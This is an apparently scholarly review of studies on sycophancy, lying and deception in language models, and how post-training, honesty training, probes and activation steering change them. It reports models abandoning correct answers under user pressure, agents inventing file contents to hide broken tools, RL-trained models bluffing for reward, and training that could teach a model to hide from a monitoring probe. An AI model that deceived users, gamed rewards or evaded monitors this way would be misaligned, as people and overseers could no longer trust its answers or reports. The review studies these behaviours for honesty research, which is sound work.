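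The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, base models and their post-trained versions agreed on which source to give more weight in 196 of 200 cases. But in conversation, when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every chat model abandoned correct answers more often than its base did, including answers it had held firmly.

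The lead and push correspond to the two terms in the earlier toy model, $a\,t$ and $b\,p$. If honesty training makes a model switch less often, measuring both would help show whether it had become firmer or less responsive to pressure. But Yao and colleagues did not read activations, and a larger lead does not necessarily mean a stronger truth signal. Post-training also made the models firmer without much improving their accuracy on most of the datasets, so they probably also held wrong answers more firmly.

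### The same average, different weak points

The largest of these studies, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), suggests that average sycophancy can hide most of what post-training changes. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They described a moral choice, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and had the user disagree. Because models often change a verdict without any pressure, they also ran a comparison in which the user made a neutral remark instead.

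In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance that the model would change its verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The developers added data containing instructions in the next stage, and within 2,000 steps the effect had grown to 59 points. Across the model lines, post-training typically changed the effect by about 11 points, increasing it in some and reducing it in others.

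The cases on which a model yielded changed far more. In one case, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Two developers had each trained a chat model from the same Llama base. When the user disagreed with the inserted verdict, the chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's chat model.

Huang and Cai measured how well one checkpoint's pattern of yielding to pressure predicts another's, after accounting for verdicts that change without pressure. For the released version of Tülu-3 8B, using its own checkpoint from after preference training as the predictor removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a model trained from the same base by a different route. Using base models as predictors usually removed even less.

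They also checked whether activations contain information about this pattern that behaviour does not yet show. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models, adding the base model's activations to the prediction removed a further 17% to 18% of the error. Activations from unrelated models also helped a little, so not all of this information was specific to the model line. Predicting which cases a later model will yield on also doesn't show that training used the same information to produce the pattern.

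An honesty-trained model could therefore have the same average score as its predecessor but yield to pressure on different questions. The average also can't show whether training fixed the same weakness everywhere or removed some weaknesses and added others. But Huang and Cai inserted the first verdict themselves, and many moral judgments are open to argument. A model that changes such a verdict may be giving its own view, so these results concern yielding to pressure more than honesty.

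The three studies' results for base models differ partly because their tests differ. Yao and colleagues found that base models largely resist an objection given without reasons. Huang and Cai found that many yield to a stated opinion, and Yang and colleagues found that they often yield to rebuttals, some of which included reasons and citations. A model that abandons an answer after reading a citation may be treating it as evidence, which isn't necessarily sycophancy.

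### A circuit that training turns up

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) link a change between training stages to specific computations in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied "caving", in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option after a cue. The cue might be a user's guess, an earlier wrong answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a mislabelled example.

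In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads to the activity they had without the cue reversed between 69% and 92% of the switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The heads seem to have had this role before post-training, because giving an aligned model the base model's weights for these heads barely changed how often the cue made it switch. Outside multiple choice, the same heads played only a modest role.

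The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took the checkpoints from before and after this stage and swapped their attention patterns for the same prompt in six middle layers. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in both Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Correct answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

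This is good causal evidence of rerouting, although here the change made the models easier to mislead. The location is less certain. In Tülu, some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far, apparently because they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. The swap therefore failed a test the researchers set in advance. They then ran new controls that avoided that layer, and all of these moved the effect by less than 30%.

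A similar swap between a model and its honesty-trained version could test whether training had changed how the model attends to pressure. Researchers would also need to check that the model hadn't just learned to ignore users. Gupta and colleagues found that reducing attention to cues in Gemma-2-2B removed about three quarters of both the harm from wrong cues and the help from correct ones.

Their work also identifies a problem with comparing base and chat models. Four of the six base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In that format, post-training seemed to increase caving in four models. In plain text, which both versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Format could also explain some of the difference that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found between base and chat models, since its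 sycophancy data come from conversations with a user.

### What caused the differences

Comparing stages narrows down when a change occurred but doesn't isolate its cause, because each stage introduces new data, a new objective and a different amount of training at once. Huang and Cai acknowledge this limit in their own results. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears during supervised fine-tuning may have originated in that earlier preference training.

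Tülu-3 70B developed the suspicion of lower-status posters that AlDahoul and Zaki measured, but Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1 70B, trained from the same base model, did not. The cause must therefore lie somewhere in Tülu's post-training. But the two post-training recipes differ in almost everything, and each public model usually comes from a single training run, so some differences between models could be accidents of that run.

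The cause can be hard to find even when the training data is available. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations used in OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning for examples that paired lower-status jobs with doubt, but found no dataset that could explain the effect. They say the decisive test would be to retrain the model with and without the suspected data.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained misleading cues. In chat format, the resulting model caved to pressure at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. A few hundred examples can therefore change how a model responds to pressure, whatever they are about. Honesty datasets are often no larger than that, so a change seen after honesty training may not be due to the honesty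 content.

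## Experiments that train for honesty and measure the model before and after

To isolate the effect of honesty training, an experiment must measure a model before and after the training and compare the change with that from a sham run. The closest existing test is the anti-sycophancy experiment in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, in which Manay Pandey trained two models to stop agreeing with mistaken users. The models' behaviour changed a great deal, but the internal signal that Pandey tracked with a probe hardly changed.

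### Anti-sycophancy training with a sham control

Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. The training was light, with LoRA adapters on only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer and about 250 updates, which took at most an hour on one GPU.

The probe is trained on examples of mistaken and correct users and then tested on detecting false statements, so its AUROC measures how much signal the two tasks share.

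| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy after anti-sycophancy training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe AUROC before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe AUROC after anti-sycophancy training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe AUROC after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Both declines in AUROC are inside the preset margin of 0.05, although the uncertainty discussed earlier leaves the Gemma result open.

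The behavioural test used 50 new trivia questions with two prompts each, all in the training template. Because the domain, format and incentive were the same as in training, this isn't a held-out test in the sense used here. Pandey did not check whether the trained models also resisted pressure that was worded differently or applied over several turns, or whether they lied less when told to lie. The experiment therefore can't show what produces broad honesty gains, because it didn't establish that any occurred.

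The test was also small. Only half of the 100 prompts involve a mistaken user, and all four sycophancy rates are multiples of 2%, so the counts out of 50 probably fell from 14 to 1 in Mistral and from 26 to 14 in Gemma. Mistral's drop is far too large to be chance. Gemma's drop of 24 points has a 95% interval of very roughly 5 to 43 points.

### What the sham runs control for

Pandey reports the probe's AUROC after sham training but not the sycophancy rate. The sham runs therefore show that fine-tuning alone barely affects the probe, but not whether it changes sycophancy. This omission matters because in Gupta and colleagues' work, about 200 ordinary conversations were enough to change how often a model gave in to pressure.

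DPO can also change sycophancy through data that seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. The study then trained 15 models on pairs in which one "teacher" model wrote the preferred replies and another wrote the rejected ones. The ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Data from two different teachers would therefore make a poor control, even on neutral subjects. Pandey's shuffled labels avoid this problem because the preferred and rejected replies come from the same pool.

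A probe may also fail to identify the data that cause such a change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a sycophancy probe to filter OLMo 3's preference data, but removing 30,000 pairs reduced the resulting sycophancy only slightly compared with the baselines.

The paper's descriptions of its sham runs don't fully match. The main text says they used "neutral pairs", while the more detailed appendix says they used the original prompts with shuffled labels. For Mistral, the paper gives the probe's layer only as "peak", which suggests that Pandey chose the layer where the probe worked best. It also doesn't say whether Pandey kept the same probe after training or refitted it. If Pandey refitted it for each version of the model, the stable AUROC shows that mistaken users and false statements still share a signal after training, but that signal could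 have moved.

Reducing sycophancy doesn't always make a model more honest. The model can learn to keep its answer even when the user gives it good reason to reconsider. To address this, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) built separate preference data for resisting pressure and for updating rationally, and combined them in a third training set. Pandey's pairs include cases where the user is correct, which should discourage reflexive disagreement, but Pandey's paper doesn't report how often the trained models still agreed with correct users.

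Together, the probe results are evidence against a stronger truth signal being the main cause of the drop in sycophancy, at least in Mistral. They are equally consistent with rerouting and with a local patch, because the training and test prompts had the same wording.

### A change that the probe missed

Pandey also removed the direction for one task and measured the effect on the other. In Mistral before training, removing the sycophancy direction made the "lying gap" 11% larger. The paper doesn't define this gap, but it is presumably the difference between the model's responses to true and false statements. After training, the same removal made the gap 18% smaller. Removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 14% before training (95% interval 9.9% to 18.9%) and by 22% afterwards, which is outside that interval. Pandey concludes that training coupled the two tasks more tightly.

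So something did change in Mistral. The probe's AUROC could stay almost the same despite this, since a probe doesn't measure what later layers use. But Pandey reports only AUROC for the sham-trained models, not ablations, so the tighter coupling could be a side effect of fine-tuning.

The evidence from Gemma is weaker still, because Pandey reports only its ablation results after training. Removing the sycophancy direction shrank the lying gap by 54%, and removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 42%. Simple geometry suggests that the untrained model might have given similar figures. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, removing one of them leaves the other with a share

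$$1 - c^2$$

of its original strength. Before training, the cosine between Gemma's two directions was 0.66 in a late layer. The expected loss is $0.66^2 = 0.44$, or 44% in either direction, which lies between the two results. The formula is only a rough guide, since it could never produce the larger gap that Pandey found in untrained Mistral.

The meaning of "reduced sycophancy" is also unclear here. The trained Mistral model agreed with mistaken users 2% of the time, probably once in 50 prompts, and a single case can't be reduced by 22%. Pandey must have used a finer measure, perhaps the difference between the model's output scores for mistaken and correct users. A reduction in that difference would mean the model distinguished less between the two, which isn't the same as becoming more honest.

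### Two releases of Llama

Meta released Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights with different post-training. Pandey treats the pair as a natural experiment because Llama-3.3 agreed with mistaken users about a tenth as often as Llama-3.1. The comparison is uncontrolled because Meta could have changed many things between the two, and there is no sham-trained version for comparison.

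The paper reports that 57 of the 72 heads most important for sycophancy were also among the 72 most important for lying in Llama 3.1, compared with 51 in Llama 3.3. These counts measure overlap within each model, so they don't show whether the 51 heads in Llama 3.3 are among the 57 in Llama 3.1. The overlap also seems insensitive to behaviour. It changed little between the Llama models, although sycophancy fell tenfold. When another developer used DPO to turn a Mistral model into Zephyr-7B, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the heads' rankings for sycophancy and lying only went from 0.846 to 0.848. The overlap therefore can't explain either change in sycophancy.

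The ablation results are more informative. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 in Llama 3.3. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing models that start at such different rates (39% and 3.5%), so the table also gives each rate as the log-odds of correcting the user.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39% | 3.5% |
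| Sycophancy with the direction removed | 49.5% | 30.5% |
| Log-odds of correcting the user | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Log-odds with the direction removed | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Contribution of the direction | 0.4 | 2.5 |

In the earlier toy model, the honesty score was $a\,t - b\,p$, and removing the truth signal removed the $a\,t$ term. If we treat the log-odds as that score, the direction's contribution corresponds to $a\,t$, which rose by 2.1. The log-odds rose by 2.9 in total, so about 70% of the improvement came from the model relying more on this direction, and the rest came from something else, such as a weaker response to pressure.

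This calculation is crude because Pandey computed the direction separately for each model, so it may not represent quite the same thing in both, and because an ablation can raise agreement just by confusing the model. Still, if the new post-training had only weakened the pressure to agree, the direction's contribution should have stayed near 0.4. Pandey did not run the probe comparisons on Llama 3.3, so we don't know whether the signal itself grew or later layers gave it more weight.

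### Does training mask the circuit?

Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the shared circuit without removing it. The claim that the circuit remains is well supported, at least in the sense that sycophancy and lying still involve many of the same heads after training. But "masks" is a strange word because it suggests that a harmful mechanism survives beneath good behaviour. These heads carry the signal that a statement is wrong, which a more honest model would need, and silencing them in Gemma-2-2B made the model much more sycophantic. In Llama 3.3, the signal appears to influence the answer more after training than before, which is close to the opposite of masking.

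Training might improve the model's behaviour but leave intact the pathway that makes it agree despite the signal. Models not trained against sycophancy show some evidence of such an override. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) ran the same question with and without a user's opinion and copied activations at a critical layer from one run to the other. Copying from the run without an opinion suppressed sycophancy, and copying in the other direction induced it. Pandey found a similar pattern by translating each layer's activations into a provisional answer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between honest and sycophantic cases peaked before the final layer and then shrank, as if later layers had partly overridden what earlier layers computed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was widest at the final layer, so this method found no override in the model family where post-training had the largest effect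 on sycophancy.

Pandey suggests that prompts which restore the agreement pathway might bring sycophancy back. Trying such prompts on the trained models would be the most useful test of the masking claim, but the paper doesn't do this. The prompts could use new wordings, repeated pressure or a stronger reason to agree.

### Training on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, training models to give wrong answers. The study made two LoRA versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. It trained one version on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. It then tested whether a probe could distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

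The probe succeeded almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for all five models. The same kind of probe had scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the original models, so fine-tuning raised the score by 0.16 to 0.28. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that a truth signal grew stronger, because the two scores measure different things. With only one original model, the first probe could use only differences between correct and wrong answers, while the later probe could also use any difference between the two fine-tuned versions.

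To test how much that could matter, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished these two versions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. LoRA training evidently leaves traces that a probe can detect, whatever the training data are about.

A small calculation shows how a fingerprint can produce the whole gain. Suppose correct and wrong answers are 1.19 standard deviations apart in the original model, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Fine-tuning leaves that gap alone but moves the two versions 5 standard deviations apart in an unrelated direction. The total separation is then $\sqrt{1.19^2 + 5^2} = 5.14$, and

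$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5.14}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.9999.$$

The probe is now nearly perfect, although the truth signal is exactly as strong as it was.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, mainly because the average cosine between their directions was below 0.05. This is not enough to show that they are separate, because each pair of fine-tuned versions has its own fingerprint. The control pair's fingerprint could be nearly at right angles to the honesty direction even if the honesty direction were only the other pair's fingerprint. A better test would train a probe on correct and wrong answers within a single fine-tuned version, where both sets of activations carry the same fingerprint.

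Several other results suggest that the probe was detecting which version it was given more than whether an answer was true. In four of the models, the probe was perfect by the third layer, which is probably too early for the model to have computed whether an answer is right. The probe also transferred to school and university exam questions, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, as it would if it were only detecting the version.

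The paraphrase test is harder to explain. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and the paper concludes that the direction depends heavily on wording. But a probe that detects a fingerprint should still work after rewording, and it is odd for a probe to handle new subjects better than new phrasing. A limitation listed in the paper may explain the drop. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and may have used different LoRA settings for the versions in this test. A probe that had learned the fingerprints of one pair would fail on another pair, however the questions were worded.

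Steering did not help, because steering strong enough to change the error rate often turned the output into repeated fragments. Without steering, the honest versions' answers counted as incorrect 43% to 53% of the time, so it isn't clear that the training had made them reliably truthful. Zolfaghari also doesn't claim that the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones, so by the definition used here, they may have been mistaken rather than dishonest.

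### Rewarding a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, avoided the fingerprint problem by fitting a probe before training and applying it to the trained model. Their main task gives a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model earns the reward for answering "no" only if it lists everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. Answering "yes" earns a smaller reward even without a valid proof, so when the goal doesn't follow, the model can bluff and be certain of a reward.

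Let $b$ be the reward for the bluff, $r$ the reward for a valid honest answer, and $p$ the share of honest attempts that are valid. An honest attempt earns $p\,r$ on average, so bluffing earns more when $p\,r < b$. In one set of runs, $p\,r$ started at 95% of $b$. With the checker in place, honesty fell at first, but the model's honest attempts improved enough to earn more than bluffing, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. Bottman and Oblomkov compared these with runs that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Practice could not raise the average reward in those runs, and honesty collapsed in all of them.

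In models whose honesty had collapsed, the probe fitted before training could still detect whether the goal followed from the facts and rules. This is good evidence that training can change honesty without destroying the truth signal. The training updated all of the model's weights, and each solvable problem had an unsolvable twin with the same facts, number of rules and length, so the probe couldn't rely on those cues. The model also had to work out the answer, whereas the prompt in Jayabahu's game stated the secret value. The signal's survival was not guaranteed, since reinforcement learning on code lowered the score of Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe by 0.15.

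If training can remove honesty this way, honesty training might restore it the same way, by changing how the model uses a signal that was there all along. The runs that fell and recovered are well suited to testing this, by applying the same probe before the fall, at the lowest point and after the recovery. Results from one small model and one kind of logic puzzle are weak evidence for a general rule, though. Jayabahu found an apparent difference between deception learned from rewards and deception under instructions, but it did not replicate in other model families.

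### Training the activations directly

The results most favourable to a shared mechanism come from an older study, *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024). Ackerman built an honesty vector for Llama-2-13b-chat from true and false statements. In the honest examples, the prompt told the model to pretend it was always honest, and the answer was correct. In the dishonest examples, the prompt told it to be dishonest when that was useful, and the answer was wrong. Ackerman then trained an "honesty-tuned" copy of the model to align its activations with this vector in seven middle layers, while also rewarding correct answers. A "truth-tuned" copy was trained only to give correct answers to the same statements.

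Both copies did well on simple facts. Ackerman then gave them 20 morally awkward questions and 21 prompts with a reason to lie, such as one that cast the model as a travel agent whose customer asks about complaints against a resort. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each copy's replies with the original model's. They rated the honesty-tuned copy more honest in 60% to 76% of cases and less honest in 10% to 19%. The truth-tuned copy did not differ significantly from the original on either set.

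Ackerman also measured how closely the activations matched the honesty vector while the models answered TruthfulQA questions. The truth-tuned copy matched it less than the original model did, which Ackerman took as a sign that the copy found correct answers through a different mechanism. Only the copy with a stronger honesty signal became more honest on unfamiliar tasks. Likewise, when Ackerman trained models to be dishonest, the effect carried over to open-ended questions if the training aligned activations with the opposite vector, but not if it used wrong answers.

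This is the expected result if broad honesty gains require a change in a shared mechanism, but several other explanations are possible. The vector came partly from instructions to pretend to be honest, so the training may have taught the model to act as if it had received those instructions. The two methods also modified different parts of the network. The learning rate for training on answers alone seems to have been ten times lower, so the truth-tuned copy may just have changed less.

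The lower match is weak evidence for a different mechanism, because a cosine can fall without loss of the signal. For example, an honesty vector $(1, 0)$ and an activation $(3, 4)$ have a cosine of $3/5 = 0.6$. If training changes the activation to $(3, 6)$, the cosine falls to $3/\sqrt{45} \approx 0.45$, even though the component along the honesty vector is still 3. A fingerprint like the one Zolfaghari found could lower the cosine in this way.

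The honesty-tuned copy's close match to the vector isn't evidence of anything, because the training rewarded that match directly. The blog post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* gives an idea of what can go wrong with this kind of training. The forbidden technique is training a model against a tool meant to monitor it, which could teach the model to hide what the tool looks for. The post describes the opposite, training Llama 3.1 8B to make its lies easier to detect. Its author fitted a deception probe on role-play scenarios, then fine-tuned the model to help that probe, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original outputs.

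The probe got better at detecting lies in role-play examples that neither it nor the model had trained on, but worse at detecting other kinds of deception, including simple falsehoods told under instructions to be dishonest. Halving the size of the LoRA adapters helped, but the probe never regained its original performance on those tests. The author puts the odds at five to one that the model learned to strengthen something that happens to accompany deception in the role-play data, rather than a real but narrow aspect of deception.

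This experiment used one model, and its author describes it as mainly a learning project. It still shows why researchers should test a probe on unfamiliar kinds of dishonesty both before and after honesty training. The probe's score can rise on new examples from the training distribution while the signal becomes less general.

Another early study came close to tracking an honesty direction through training. In *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Kannan (2024) fine-tuned two small GPT-2 models on trivia and extracted an honesty vector at nine points during fine-tuning. Kannan compared the vectors with each other only as heat maps, and used each one to modify the training loss and scored the resulting model on 100 trivia questions.

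The smaller model's scores fluctuated, from 0.21 after 7,200 steps to 0.58 after 9,600 and 0.39 after 10,800, compared with 0.20 without any vector. Kannan interprets the peaks, which occurred at the same two points in both models, as critical periods when steering works best. But the scoring gave full marks to any reply that resembled a refusal to answer, so a vector that made the model apologise more often would have scored highly. The study doesn't show whether the honesty direction changed.

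### An honesty gain without an internal measurement

Some experiments provide only behavioural evidence. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* trained Llama-3.1-8B on customer service conversations that ended with the customer getting what the policy owed them. On new cases from the same eight areas of business, the share of conversations with a lie fell from 51% to 40% (the 95% interval for the drop was 3 to 18 points). The model's ability to work out what customers were owed stayed about the same.

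This was the only clear reduction among the methods tested. DPO and reinforcement learning gave smaller changes that could be due to chance, as did both methods tested on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The successful training never graded honesty itself. When the researchers selected conversations by whether a judge had found a lie, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%. The model may therefore have learned to grant valid requests, and so had less to lie about.

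The study took no internal measurements of the trained models, but a separate pilot suggests a way to do so. The pilot used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they favour, to track how strongly models without this training leaned towards "yes, this customer is eligible". Orders to deny eligibility had little effect on this signal at the end of the customer's question, but lowered it at the moment of decision.

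Taking the same measurement before and after honesty training could help distinguish two explanations. A stronger truth signal should increase the lean towards "yes" as early as the question, whereas rerouting should leave the lean at the question unchanged and reduce the drop at the decision. The pilot used the same two base models as the training experiments, so the measurements before training already exist. Unfortunately, the signal was clearer in Qwen3.5-27B, while the clear honesty gain was in Llama.

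## Steering and ablation tests of whether a representation causes the honesty gain

To show that a signal affects what a model says, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change, because measuring it before and after honesty training can't show this. Several experiments that changed a signal this way have made models more honest, but most used models with no honesty training, so they provide little evidence about how such training works.

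### Signals that a model carries but may not use

Suppose a model records that a claim is false in two numbers of its activation. The first number is precise and the second is noisy, but only the second feeds into the answer. A trained probe will rely mostly on the first. It will detect falsehoods well, yet adding its direction to the activations will hardly change what the model says. More generally, if later layers score the honest answer as $u \cdot a$, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $a$ changes the score by

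$$\alpha\,(u \cdot v),$$

which is zero when $v$ is at right angles to $u$, however well $v$ separates true from false.

Something like this may explain a result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along the general and domain-specific truth directions they had found, using 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed $\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%.

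These effects are tiny and were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The researchers suspect that the general direction is just a sum of narrower ones, and that only those narrower directions may influence the output. They also note that the questions were purely factual, while the general direction mixes in sycophancy, and that the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. Moreover, nobody was pressing the model to lie, so the test measured whether a direction helps the model pick out facts. A direction that controls whether the model admits what it knows could fail this test and still matter when the model is under pressure to lie.

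In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham (2026) found a clearer split between reading deception from a model's representations and controlling it through them. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive to, and distinguished fabrication from omission. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception.

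In the steering test, the direction from the other source worked better. The table shows deception scores before and after Luikham subtracted each direction. Another language model assigned the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
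| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Order, fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Order, omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

The instructed direction did better in three of the four rows, and much better on orders to deceive. Unexpectedly, the directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. A researcher who chose directions by probe accuracy would have rejected them.

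Luikham also used random directions as a control. In scenarios with an incentive where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions of the same size made 35% honest, so some lies evidently disappear when the model is disturbed in any way.

### Steering that makes models more honest

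Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, steered an agent built on Qwen3-14B that had no instruction or incentive to deceive. Its tasks contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or cover it up, for example by inventing the file's contents. For each type of task, they took the difference between the average activations from honest and deceptive runs, then averaged these differences across task types to get an honesty direction.

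They also trained a detector to predict deception from activations before the agent had committed itself. In 500 test runs, half of them deceptive without steering, they steered only the 264 that the detector flagged. Honest outcomes across all 500 runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 became invalid.

The other 48 flagged runs would have been honest without steering, but 13 of them (27%) became deceptive with it. This is odd for a push towards honesty and suggests that steering partly just disturbed the runs, so some of the 121 corrections may also have come from disturbance. The main results can't show how many, because they compare steering with no steering, not with a random push of the same size. The researchers also chose the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test runs, which probably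 makes the gain look a little larger than it is.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the broadest effects from a single direction. The study used 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The honesty direction came from a classifier trained on the model's replies to the two versions.

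Adding the same vector to every token damaged the model's general abilities, so the study tested two methods that change only activations on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves them to a fixed target among the honest activations. The other reflects them across the boundary, so activations near the boundary barely move.

The target method raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, the largest of the gains mentioned earlier, and the reflection method raised it to 75.5%, the smallest. In Among Us, a game in which two impostors must lie to the other players to win, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the reflection method. The direction also helped an investigating model uncover behaviours that other researchers had trained models to have but not admit. The investigating model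 found 80% to 90% of these behaviours, compared with about 40% when it used an earlier honesty-steering tool.

The lower figures for MASK and Among Us are safer to rely on, because a model can score as more honest just by becoming less capable. An impostor that plays badly will lose even if it is still trying to lie, and MASK doesn't count an evasive reply as a lie. On Llama, the target method made the model worse at ordinary tasks, while the reflection method largely preserved its abilities. But a gain of about 22 points on MASK with little loss of ability is strong evidence that the direction affects honesty.

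The study also applied the original model's direction to a Llama checkpoint fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection, almost the same scores as steering produced in the original model. Successful steering shows only that the old and new directions overlap, as with the persona vectors from early pretraining. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. Testing that would require comparing the old direction with one extracted from the fine-tuned model, as Du and colleagues did for factual truth.

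### What steering an unchanged model leaves open

If adding a direction to the activations of a model without honesty training makes it honest, then the direction can produce honesty, but honesty training may work in a different way.

In the earlier toy model, adding 2 units along the truth direction makes the model honest, but so does rerouting, which leaves the truth signal unchanged. If training worked by rerouting, the steered model and the trained model would give the same answers through different mechanisms.

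Four kinds of experiment could show whether honesty training used a particular direction. All of them need the checkpoints from before and after training, and a held-out test on which the trained model is more honest. Let $a_0(x)$ and $a_1(x)$ be the activations on prompt $x$ before and after training, and let $\hat v$ be the direction scaled to length one.

An ablation test removes the direction from the trained model and checks whether the held-out gains disappear. The experimenter must also ablate the untrained model, because its honest answers may depend on the direction too. In the toy model, removing the truth signal lowers a rerouted model's score from +1 to 0 and the untrained model's score from −1 to −2. The rerouted model is still 2 points ahead, so the ablation removed none of its gain from training. Without the untrained model for comparison, its drop to 0 would look like a loss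 of that gain.

**Adding the average difference.** The experimenter runs both models on the same $N$ prompts, computes

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[a_1(x_i) - a_0(x_i)\bigr],$$

and adds $d$ to the untrained model's activations on the held-out test. If the untrained model becomes honest, a constant shift is enough to produce the gain. Adding only the part of $d$ along $\hat v$, and then only the rest, would show whether the honesty direction is responsible. The difference produced by sham training makes a good control.

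A negative result is weaker evidence, because adding a constant shift can't reproduce a sharper truth signal. Suppose training moves true statements from 1 to 3 along the truth direction and leaves false ones at 0. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is 1. Adding 1 to every statement in the untrained model puts true statements at 2 and false ones at 1, so the gap between them is still 1.

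**Patching between checkpoints.** For each prompt, the experimenter replaces the untrained model's activation with

$$a_0(x) + \hat v\,\bigl(\hat v \cdot [a_1(x) - a_0(x)]\bigr),$$

which copies over the trained model's value along the direction and nothing else. This avoids the problem with averages, because each prompt gets its own shift. Copying the whole activation would tell the experimenter much less. Near the output, it contains the trained model's answer, so the untrained model would become honest whatever had changed inside.

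**Editing the weight update.** Let $\Delta W$ be the change that training made to a weight matrix whose output goes into the activation. The experimenter removes the part that writes along the direction,

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W - \hat v \hat v^\top \Delta W,$$

and adds $\Delta W'$ to the original weights instead of $\Delta W$. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used the same formula to delete a direction from whole weight matrices. Applying it to the update alone leaves intact everything that the untrained model already wrote along the direction.

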